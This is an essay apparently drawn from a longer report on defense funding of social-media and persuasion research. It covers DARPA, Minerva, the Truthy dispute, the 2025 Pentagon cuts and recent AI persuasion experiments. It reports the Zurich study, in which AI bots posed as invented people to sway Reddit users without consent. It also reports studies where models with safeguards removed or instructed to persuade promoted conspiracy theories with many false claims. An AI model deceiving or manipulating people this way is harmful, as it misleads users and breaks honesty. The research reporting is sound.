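Cornell's press release made the controversy worse. It originally credited the Army Research Office with funding the study, but Cornell amended it to say there had been no external funding, according to The Week's *Was Facebook's 'creepy' study funded by the US military?*. eTeknix's *Facebooks Emotion Study Now Linked to the Military* reports that an Army spokesman said the Army had neither paid for the study nor asked for the correction.

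There was one apparent link to military funding. Firstpost's *Facebook's News Feed manipulation experiment got military backing* relayed an Army spokesperson's statement that Cornell had sought military money for the same research in 2008. Cornell's spokesman replied, in an article reposted by Transcend, that Hancock had asked the Minerva program that year to fund a study of language. Minerva had turned him down, and the proposal had nothing to do with Facebook or the spread of emotions. Even the Army described only a request for money, so the evidence is strongly against Army funding. The mistake in the press release may have been a mix-up with another project.

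Army funding would probably have made this experiment harder to run. Cornell's review board could not have treated it as a private Facebook project, and the law on defense-funded experiments would probably have required participants' consent beforehand.

### Unwitting participants and Occupy

In July 2014, days after the Facebook story broke, the *Guardian* reported on DARPA's social media studies. The newspaper relied on documents DARPA had posted on its own website, according to Common Dreams (2014). Statewatch's *US military studied how to influence Twitter users in Darpa-funded research* quotes the findings that some researchers had messaged "unwitting participants" and that the list of projects included a study of how Occupy activists used Twitter.

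According to The Next Web, DARPA replied that it supported the analysis of "publicly available discussions" and that researchers could not use personally identifiable information. This is a reasonable answer about Occupy if the researchers only studied public tweets in bulk. It doesn't answer the complaint about the messages, because anyone who writes to a stranger and records the reply is doing more than analyzing a public discussion. A review board may have waived consent for those studies, but DARPA didn't say so in its statement.

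### The attack on Truthy

The Occupy study was probably Indiana University's, since its researchers had published one. A month later, the same group came under attack from the right. It had a $919,917 grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a project nicknamed Truthy, which studied how information spreads on Twitter. An article on August 25, 2014 accused the government of building a database to police political speech. Fox News took up the story, and by that Thursday its coverage had reached nearly 3.5 million viewers, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How misinformation goes viral*.

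The critics' best evidence was the grant's own summary, which described a plan to detect "political smears, astroturfing, misinformation and other social pollution", according to The Washington Times (2014). Astroturfing means faking grassroots support. In October Ajit Pai, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, compared the project to something out of George Orwell. Representative Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, called it a "misuse of public funds", according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Seeking the Truthy* (2014).

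*The Truth about Truthy* (2014), the researchers' response from the Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research, says their software looked at how messages spread and took no account of their politics. For example, an email sent to a million addresses at once is probably spam, whether or not its contents are true. The response also denies that the project was a way to define misinformation. Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini told Good Authority that they studied millions of public tweets in bulk and did not monitor individuals.

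This argument is convincing for most of the published research, but such software could not do everything promised in the grant summary. A pattern of retweets may show that someone is faking popular support, but it can't show that a political claim is a smear, because that requires someone to judge what the message says.

The Washington Free Beacon reported that the team had deleted pages from the project's website that tracked people who used the hashtag for "Top Conservatives on Twitter", including each user's partisanship. Menczer replied that this was only a demonstration site. The data were public, but the pages fit poorly with the claim that the project didn't monitor individuals. They were still far from censorship, since only Twitter could remove a post or an account.

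Smith and the House majority leader, Kevin McCarthy, threatened to cut off the Truthy project's funding, according to InformationWeek's *Truthy Project Not Orwellian, IT Groups Tell Congress*. Five computing societies wrote to Congress on November 4 to defend the project. Six days later, Smith told the NSF's director that the grant was meant to set standards for political discussion online. The team kept working and published most of its papers on bots and campaigns afterward.

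### The Arizona State documents

In 2013 an anonymous source told a website that Corman's project at Arizona State was secret research on mind control. The source claimed that DARPA planned to stop political dissent by remotely stimulating people's brains with magnetic fields. John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, asked the government for the project's records in August. In November the government gave him 29 pages in full, including the grant from DARPA and two progress reports, all for unclassified work.

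According to the reports, the team was making 22 90-second videos based on stories known to Christians or Muslims, to test whether familiar plots are more persuasive. The researchers showed drafts to groups of Christians, Muslims and Hindus, and found that many people who had learned English as a second language didn't know the word "coroner".

They also ran a test with 60 students and analyzed the answers of the 46 who had grown up Christian. Those who watched a video felt more positive and more absorbed than those who watched none, but their attitudes and intentions were no different. The researchers cautioned that they tested only two unfinished videos on a small group. Although the test is weak evidence about whether such stories persuade, it is good evidence that the team was far from able to control minds.

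DARPA planned for the project to last 54 months, but the records cover only the first months, so they don't rule out a later experiment with magnetic stimulation. But this kind of stimulation requires a coil held close to the head, so nobody could do it secretly from a distance. At the start, DARPA had committed only $895,687 of the $6.1 million, and the rest depended on progress and available money.

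### Was it censorship?

In January 2023, Mike Benz, a former State Department official who runs the Foundation for Freedom Online, made a broader accusation. He claimed that military tools for tracking propaganda abroad had been used against Americans (Givas, 2023). Benz pointed to an NSF program that funded tools against misinformation and noted that they closely resembled SMISC's. He said the NSF-funded tools targeted people who doubted COVID-19 vaccines or the results of recent elections.

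Part of this is well supported. WiseDex, which received NSF money, openly said that it turned social media companies' policies into lists of specific claims and keywords that the companies could use to flag posts for their moderators. Whether this is censorship is disputed. Benz sees it as the government paying for the means to silence its critics. Others would say that the companies wrote their own rules and decided what to remove.

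The link to DARPA is much weaker. Two programs can use similar methods without sharing software, since many researchers published on the same problems. Proving a link would require a contract, shared code or an official's testimony. DARPA told Givas that it was not aware of the NSF research. It said SMISC had ended in March 2017 and had aimed to make it harder for adversaries to manipulate populations "outside the U.S."

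That may describe SMISC's purpose, but not all of its data. The program description in the 2011 call sets no such geographic limit, and the projects included the Occupy study, which covered a movement that began in New York. The Army Research Laboratory, which was not part of DARPA, also helped pay for research on tweets about the Baltimore protests. American posts are convenient test material for researchers who work in English. Critics are right that defense money paid for software trained on Americans' political arguments, even if nobody used it to silence those Americans.

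In March 2025, MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #10* called INCAS a "censorship algorithm" that worked by targeting people's "psychographic attributes", and claimed that two Army commands had used the tool in a NATO campaign to censor misinformation. DARPA did use the phrase "psychographic attributes", but to describe software that would explain which groups were responding to a foreign campaign. DARPA's public documents describe no way to delete posts, and Kettler planned to test the tools on campaigns aimed at "non-U.S. populations".

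Those documents don't show what happened afterward. DARPA wanted military and intelligence users to adopt the tools, and has not published a list of those who did. An official could ask a company to remove posts the tools had flagged, many of which would be flagged wrongly. That concern is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used INCAS this way.

The accusation was stronger against the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose mandate was limited to countering foreign propaganda. A House committee found that the center had evaded this limit by funding and promoting companies whose tools could be used on Americans, according to Racket News' *FOIA Files Arizona State University*. Congress let the center's authority expire in December 2024. The next year the Pentagon scrapped its own social science portfolio, but it cited fiscal responsibility, as Free Government Information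 notes.

### The Zurich experiment

The most serious breach of consent in these disputes had no known connection to the military. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that this went on from November 2024 to March 2025. The forum had 3.8 million members, and the bots posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

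Some of the bots used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, another a trauma counselor, and a third a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement. According to iAfrica, the researchers also told the AI models that the users had given informed consent.

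According to a draft of the paper, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often someone marked a comment as having changed their view. This measure is better than counting likes, but it doesn't show whether the change lasted. The comparison may also be unfair, because many people comment to make a joke or add a detail, while every AI comment was written to persuade.

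A spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance, as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization. The committee warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. But its advice was "not legally binding", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and the researchers did not follow all of it. An American review board can refuse to approve a federally funded study, and military reviewers can also refuse to approve one funded by a Pentagon grant.

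eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologized to the moderators for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Disclosure posed a real scientific problem, since people who know they are arguing with a bot may respond differently. But the users hadn't agreed to be deceived for the research, and some had been discussing painful subjects with people who didn't exist. The researchers could have asked the moderators to recruit volunteers who agreed to encounter some unidentified bots over the following months.

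Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). Withholding the paper denied the researchers a reward for their conduct, but it also kept other scientists from checking a striking claim that the press had already repeated.

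### What changed

DARPA's wording became more careful between 2011 and 2020, shifting from counter-messaging to "sensemaking" about foreign campaigns. The information day for INCAS applicants included a 15-minute briefing on human research before Kettler presented the program. The disputes of 2014 may have contributed to these changes, but so may Russia's interference in the 2016 election, which made foreign campaigns the obvious subject. Some of the safeguards predated the disputes, since DARPA already required ethics reviews and limits on Americans' data in 2011.

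The effect on disclosure was mixed. Indiana's team merged its two websites into one that explained the research more clearly, but critics took the deletion of old pages as a sign of guilt. DARPA's openness also caused it trouble, because reporters got their story from the project lists it regularly posted. An agency could avoid such trouble by publishing less. DARPA promised Givas openness in 2023, but it has not published the INCAS test scores.

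There is little evidence that the disputes made researchers refuse defense money. Arizona State's Global Security Initiative got 70% of its funding from defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies, according to The State Press' *New platform, old paradigm* (2023). Joshua Garland, who worked there on detecting AI-written text, was proud that his team's algorithm was outperforming all others in a large DARPA program. But reporters rarely interview people about grants they didn't apply for, so it would be hard to find researchers who avoided defense money because they feared a dispute like the one over Truthy.

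Hazel Kwon, an Arizona State researcher whose lab had also received defense money, thought it could be misleading to treat disinformation only as a foreign threat, because Americans spread so much of it themselves and often sincerely believe it. A program that studies only foreign populations is easier to defend against charges of censorship, but it leaves out much of the problem she describes.

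## How far the money changed what was studied

A scientist who studies foreign propaganda with Pentagon money might have studied it anyway. Checking whether the money changed her research means finding out what she would have done without the grant.

It is hard to tell how far the money changed what was studied, because agencies tend to fund people who already share their interests. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 social scientists plan to study propaganda, and the Pentagon gives grants to 50 of those 100. All of the grant recipients will then be studying propaganda, compared with about 5% of the other social scientists. The Pentagon hasn't changed anyone's topic in this example, even though the comparison suggests a very large effect.

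The money may still have changed the field. If the grants let those 50 people hire assistants and write four papers a year instead of two, the number of papers on propaganda rises from 200 a year to 300. Students looking for a subject, journal editors and hiring committees may notice the increase.

### Four kinds of steering

Military money could affect a field's topics, methods, people or conclusions, and each claim needs its own evidence.

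| What the money might change | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Topics | Researchers who get the money move to different subjects than similar researchers who don't |
| Methods | They study the same subjects in different ways |
| People | The money affects who enters the field, stays in it or leaves |
| Conclusions | Studies of the same question give different answers depending on who paid |

A good way to study the money's effect on topics, methods and people would be to compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one, since the two groups should be much alike. The Pentagon should have some of the necessary records. In its Minerva program for university social scientists, review panels rank the proposals they consider fundable, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020). But officials then consider the balance of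 the whole portfolio, so winners and losers may differ in subject as well as quality. The groups would also be small, since in 2018 Minerva received 52 full proposals and expected to make 10 to 12 awards.

To test whether funding affected conclusions, someone would have to compare studies that asked the same question but had different sponsors. Medical researchers have done this for drug trials and found that trials paid for by manufacturers favor the manufacturer's product more often than trials with other sponsors. It would be harder for persuasion research, because two teams rarely ask exactly the same question.

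### The dispute over Cold War research

Simpson argues that communication research probably could not have taken its present form without regular money from military, intelligence and propaganda agencies. The timing is consistent with this claim, since the field became a separate discipline, with its own colleges, courses and doctorates, between about 1950 and 1955, while those agencies were paying for much of the research. Simpson reports that for years government money made up more than 75% of the budgets of several leading research centers, including Paul Lazarsfeld's at Columbia University.

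Simpson argues that the money affected ideas too, by helping certain assumptions about communication prevail in universities. Martin (1994), reviewing Simpson's book in *How ideas are shaped*, gives an example. Martin had thought of psychological warfare as strong propaganda, and learned from the book that academics had promoted this idea. The Army's 1948 definition covered "any weapon to influence the mind of the enemy". The researchers' version was milder than their sponsor's, but this doesn't prove that the money was the reason.

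Other historians see the scholars as more independent. In a 2010 review of research on Cold War social science, David Engerman pointed to work showing that many social scientists were continuing debates that began before the Cold War. Research on persuasion also began earlier. Harold Lasswell published a book on First World War propaganda in 1927, and Lazarsfeld was studying radio audiences with Rockefeller Foundation money in the late 1930s.

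Historians of physics have had a similar argument. Paul Forman claimed in 1987 that military money had turned American physicists toward the techniques and devices the military wanted. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that it made little sense to say the money had diverted them from a truer physics.

The two sides are partly arguing about different effects. The early work of Lasswell and Lazarsfeld is good evidence that they did not get their subject from the military. Simpson's budget figures are good evidence that the government helped a small field grow large, but much weaker evidence that it changed any particular scientist's conclusions.

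### Minerva's promise

Minerva is the best-documented recent case. When Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced it in 2008, he said the military had made too many mistakes because it did not understand other countries. He invited research critical of the department and promised "complete openness and rigid adherence to academic freedom and integrity". In one call for proposals, the Department of Defense said it was seeking "foundational knowledge about sources of present and future conflict" through the program.

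The first call offered $50 million over five years. The program later spent about $20 to $22 million in a typical year, according to the National Academies. It began with one grant of around $20 million, but later grants averaged about $1.5 million over three or four years.

Anthropologists objected from the start. The American Anthropological Association asked the government to send the money through a civilian agency such as the NSF, which had long experience with peer review. An anthropologist quoted in The Flat Hat's *U.S. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ’65 announces academic research-driven effort* (2008) said researchers working for the military could not guarantee the safety of the people they studied. CounterPunch's *Social Science in Harness* (2008) predicted "limited, directed knowledge" and warned that universities facing budget cuts would find the money hard to resist.

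The Pentagon partly gave in and ran a joint competition with the NSF that funded 18 projects. But the partnership ended after one round because the two agencies managed grants too differently.

From then on Pentagon officials chose the topics, working in the defense secretary's policy and research offices until 2017, when program managers in the Army, Navy and Air Force began to propose them. The topics were broad, and applicants could suggest others. In 2018 a proposal's relevance to the military counted as much as its scientific merit. Some staff told the National Academies that relevance had swayed decisions toward particular projects, and some blamed this for scientifically weak research. This is direct evidence that the Pentagon's needs affected which proposals won, but the winners may have wanted to do that research anyway.

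### What the assessment could measure

The Pentagon itself requested the assessment. In 2018 the committee's staff interviewed 14 current and former officials. The committee sent a survey to the lead researchers on all 102 grants it could identify from 2008 to 2017, and 76 completed it. It sent another survey to 222 university research administrators, and 88 completed it. The Pentagon had no complete list of its grants, and the committee could get annual or final reports for only about half of them.

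The committee judged much of the research good. Of 138 articles in ranked journals, 46% appeared in journals in the top tenth of their fields. The median article had 1.9 times as many citations as the average for its field. These figures show that Minerva backed capable people, who might have done equally well with other funding. The committee said it could not estimate the program's causal effect because it had no suitable comparison group.

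It was less satisfied with the Pentagon's use of the research. Minerva researchers had briefed military commands and the White House national security advisor, but only about a quarter of grantees said the program had greatly increased their opportunities to deal with Pentagon staff. Half said it had not increased their opportunities to deal with Congress at all.

### Topics and methods

Supporters and critics of Minerva largely agree that it affected what researchers studied. Redden's *Pentagon Proposes Cuts to Social Science Research* (2020) quotes one of each. Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist who had worked on three Minerva grants, said the program had "pushed research in slightly different directions than it would have otherwise gone" and increased the total amount of research. Zachariah Mampilly of the City University of New York said it had "systematically shaped the topics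 and approaches" of research on political violence, and thought this was bad. He wanted more public money for research on climate change, but feared that military money would reduce the subject to its importance for the US military.

In the survey, 76% of grantees said Minerva had greatly increased their opportunities to take their research in new directions. But the question was about directions related to the topics Minerva funded, so few were likely to say no. Of the 41 who had also held NSF grants, 54% were more satisfied with Minerva's choice of topics than with the NSF's, and 10% were less satisfied. This group was likely to favor Minerva, because its members had liked the Pentagon's topics enough to apply.

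DARPA's GitHub challenge is better evidence, because it drew network researchers to an unlikely subject. Together with Shapiro's and Mampilly's accounts, it makes a fairly good case that the money changed what researchers studied. The effect was probably modest when a call for proposals was broad, since more than half of the Southern California team's SMISC papers fit none of that program's goals.

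The effect on methods seems to depend on how much the funder specifies. For its Narrative Networks program, DARPA asked for brain measurements and got them. Minerva left researchers more choice, but Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist at George Washington University, told Redden that Pentagon money still limited the methods people could use. Anthropologists have to win the trust of the people they study, which is harder with a military sponsor. Researchers who analyze government data don't have this problem.

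The numbers fit Gusterson's argument. At most six of the 102 lead researchers had doctorates in anthropology, compared with 53 in political science. But the Pentagon paid for some fieldwork, including ethnographic studies in Taiwan and Estonia. Many anthropologists may have stayed away because they objected to the sponsor, regardless of the methods it would have allowed.

### People and conclusions

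Most grantees (82%) believed Minerva had increased the number of researchers interested in national security. The median grantee involved three undergraduates, four graduate students and one postdoctoral researcher. Later, 38% received more money from Minerva for related research, and 17% received money from elsewhere in the Pentagon. This fits the idea that the program brought people into the field and kept them there.

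But the survey covered only people who had won grants. Only 12% mentioned criticism from colleagues over their funding, and anyone who dreaded that criticism would probably not have applied. Minerva's dissertation fellowships would have allowed a better test. In one round, more than 220 graduate students applied for 12 places, so someone could have followed the winners and the strongest rejected applicants to see who was still studying security ten years later.

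There is the least evidence about whether the money changed researchers' conclusions. Mampilly wrote that reliance on defense money compromised the "integrity & objectivity" of many political scientists' research, but Redden's article gives no example of an altered finding. The grantee survey had no question about whether officials had tried to influence results. Only about one grantee in 76 mentioned politicization when asked about the challenges of security research. Some studies also produced unwelcome results. Carl Hovland, for example, found that the Army's own films did little to motivate soldiers.

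Gusterson described how a sponsor could bias a whole body of research without changing any single result. Someone who suspects that American actions drive people to join insurgencies may not want to ask the Pentagon for money to study the question. If enough such researchers stay away, funded researchers will blame other causes more often, even if they all do honest work.

Gusterson compared Pentagon funding of research to tobacco companies paying for research on smoking. The comparison is fair when the research is about the Pentagon's own conduct, but less convincing for a subject like bot detection, where the Pentagon mainly needs an accurate answer.

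Conservatives have accused Minerva researchers of a different bias. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *Former Pentagon Minerva Initiative Researcher Compares Conservative Narratives to Foreign Propaganda* is one example. Even if its complaint is fair, the researcher may have held those views before receiving any Pentagon money.

### The cuts of 2025

If researchers abandon a subject when the Pentagon stops paying for it, and nothing else has changed, the money was probably what kept them working on it. Congress created a test of this in 1969, when the first Mansfield Amendment required the Pentagon's basic research to have a clear relation to a military function. A second Mansfield Amendment followed in 1973. Evans writes in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* that much of the research moved to the NSF, whose budget did not grow enough to support it.

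The Pentagon first tried to end Minerva in 2020. It planned to withdraw the research office's $11.4 million and stop 23 projects early. A spokesman said the question was whether a dollar spent on Minerva did more for military capability than a dollar spent elsewhere. Critics thought the program had "never quite delivered", according to WGBH's *As the war on terror winds down the Pentagon cuts social science* (2020). Joshua Pollack, a scholar at the Middlebury Institute, called the cut "penny wise and pound foolish". By July, Social Science Space's *Minerva Initiative Seems Likely to Avoid Untimely Death* (2020) reported that the program seemed likely to survive.

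It lasted five more years, until March 7, 2025, when the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Culls Social Science Research, Prioritizes Fiscal Responsibility* (2025) announced the end of the whole social science portfolio. The department said it would stop 91 studies, save more than $30 million in the first year and concentrate on technologies for future battlefields. Defence Leaders' *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025) reports that the department also said it recognized the value of academic research. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said more bluntly of the many climate projects, "We do training and war fighting."

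The figure of 91 seems to include more than research. A list the Department of Defense (2025) drew up later that month contains 65 research awards, nearly all from Minerva, 13 education grants, mostly for civics, and 13 dissertation fellowships of $20,000 each, which the department marked as not terminated because the money was already gone. Together these make 91. The listed yearly costs total about $19 million for research and $14 million for education, so education grants probably account for more than 40% of the announced savings.

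The list also names 11 "additional" terminations. One is a Carnegie Mellon project on covert online campaigns, apparently the one led by Kathleen Carley. Another is an Arizona State project on covert influence. Across the whole list, at least ten titles are about disinformation, propaganda or influence campaigns. Among the largest awards the department ended were:

- $4.0 million for a Washington State University project on disinformation and adversary influence operations;
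- $4.0 million for a University of Pennsylvania project on "parasocial influence", the pull of media figures whom followers feel they know, and extremism;
- $3.5 million for randomized trials at Duke University on the impact of generative AI;
- $2.1 million for a University of Oxford project on malign influence campaigns on social media.

Besides research on influence, the department ended projects on deterrence, wargaming and space. The NSF was more selective. Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that in April it began to terminate grants on misinformation and on diversity. The agency said it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe protected speech. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI. She had thought the grant was "totally safe", and she received no official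 explanation.

Researchers objected both to the Pentagon's reasoning and to the way it made the cuts. Jason Lyall, a political scientist, called the decision "short-sighted and harmful to U.S. national security", according to Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*. Some teams stood to lose the money that paid their students and laboratory staff, according to a Fast Company article reposted on QOSHE as *The Trump administration just cut Defense Department grants that research terrorism*.

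Evans, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell who lost three Pentagon projects, argued that the department might have violated Congress's authorization for the research. He also pointed out that cost overruns on a single Pentagon project can reach tens of billions of dollars. Evans had an interest in the outcome, but he is right that $30 million is tiny by the Pentagon's standards. The savings alone can't explain the decision, so the department's view of what the military needs to know must have mattered more.

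### After the money stopped

It is hard to find out what became of most of the projects. Their shared funding is gone, and Minerva's website went offline soon after the cuts, though Free Government Information notes that web archives kept copies. Many of the awards were due to end in 2025 anyway, but others had barely begun. The Pennsylvania, Duke and Washington State awards were supposed to run until 2029.

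There is no sign of a single replacement for the lost money. Congress kept the NSF's core science accounts funded in a law signed on January 23, 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026), but that funding does little for researchers whose subjects the NSF no longer supports. COSSA's *Washington Update* (2026) reported in June that the president's next budget request again called for sweeping cuts to the agencies that fund social science.

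The Pentagon is still interested in influence. Its list of cancelled awards includes none from DARPA. DARPA's INCAS program is complete, but it was originally scheduled to end around 2025, so its end isn't evidence of a change in policy. Another DARPA program, Intrinsic Cognitive Security, dates from 2023 and addresses a much narrower problem than propaganda, which is how to protect people wearing mixed-reality headsets from attacks on their perception and attention.

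The clearest new commitment is the National Center for Narrative Intelligence. It is meant to train staff and advise the department's leaders, so it will probably be closer to the Pentagon's immediate needs than Minerva was. According to Bill Sponsor, a 2026 Senate defense bill also has a section titled "Report on emerging technology and cognitive warfare". In an interview with Peniston (2026), *Shaped charges from coffee grounds?*, the Pentagon's science chief, Joseph Jewell, emphasized AI, biotechnology and new ways of making things. These choices suggest the Pentagon still wants to know about influence but is less willing to let university social scientists study it at length.

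The cuts could eventually provide the comparison that the National Academies lacked. Deterrence and misinformation researchers both lost Minerva money in the same month, but only the misinformation researchers then lost NSF support for their subject. Suppose that by 2030, 30% of the deterrence group and 60% of the misinformation group have changed topics. The 30-point difference would suggest that losing civilian funding as well mattered a great deal. But misinformation researchers have also faced political attacks and lost access to social media data, and either could drive people away.

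Someone would also have to check whether the people who left the subject lost interest or couldn't afford to continue. Their publications from 2025 and 2026 won't help much, because most will report research the Pentagon had already paid for.

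## AI persuasion experiments and who paid for them

In March 2025, while the Pentagon was ending its social science grants, researchers in Britain were testing whether a conversation with AI can change someone's political opinions. Several of them worked for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

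Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned them either to talk with a model that argued for the statement, for about nine minutes on average, or to a control group that nobody tried to persuade. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterward. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a clear difference at the end must come from the conversation.

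The defense programs produced little evidence of this kind. Researchers in SMISC, SocialSim and INCAS mostly measured posts and accounts, and Arizona State's test of its videos was very small.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of a model's size, its later training, its instructions and its knowledge of the person it was talking to. Size is hard to isolate because companies train their models in different ways and keep the details secret. The team therefore took open models of many sizes and gave them all the same training in conversation. Among these, every tenfold increase in the computing used to build the model added about 1.8 points to its effect. Across all the models, including those from companies, the best estimate was

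gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computing behind the smaller and the larger model. A model with 100 times the computing would gain about 3.2 points. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently. By the formula, it would take about 160 times as much computing to gain that much from size alone.

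The team also trained some models specifically to persuade. The method that worked used a second model, which had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted change. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models but only about 0.6 to that of companies' models. It raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could use this method if it had the conversations to learn from. Those are harder to get because someone has to measure people's opinions before and after each one.

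Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for those told to use facts and evidence. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values did worse than both. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. The average gain was about 5%, far below the 50% in the advertising study that Kettler cited, though that study measured purchases rather than opinions.

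The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and many of the claims were wrong. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, the checking model's accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

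The study doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the team told one model to make up information, it persuaded people no better than before, though this was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the settings, false claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

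### Candidates and conspiracy theories

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, this was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger than in the United States.

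*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later, and that a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure produced shifts of 10 points or more. Most people had probably thought less about the measure than about Trump and Harris. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the results may not hold for a campaign that hides its purpose.

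In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence chosen for that person, while a control group talked with the model about something else. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and still reported a reduction of about 20% in their summary.

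Follow-up studies support the result. *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, varied the conversation in several ways and found that the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when few facts could have been available. A recent review puts the average effect of such conversations at 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

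The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned each of them a model that argued for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version had about the same effects, so its safeguards made little difference.

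Newer models varied more. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories effectively when told to, and between 41% and 89% of their supporting claims were false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Models rarely refuse to argue about ordinary politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested models from four companies on immigration and the minimum wage, and every chatbot followed its instructions to persuade.

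Participants were more careful about what they would share. Costello and colleagues had them write mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to share posts that supported it, but arguments for it had little effect on sharing. Nobody published the posts, so it is unclear whether people would be as careful on a real site.

### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

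Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models from four companies with skilled people. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking with a person or a machine. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a control group.

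| Persuader | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The models' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. AI might therefore have less of an advantage in speech, where it can't deliver words as quickly. In a recent experiment, an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans to argue about politics, but the only comparison that Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a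 Russian news summary, mentions is between male and female AI voices, which were about equally persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked former participants for their opinions again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The models had also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, raising the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

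Changing people's opinions may take different kinds of persuasion than getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Instructing the models to use facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but gained signatures mainly among those who did.

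The researchers found no correlation between a model's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. They compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a change on an opinion scale as a forecast of votes or protests.

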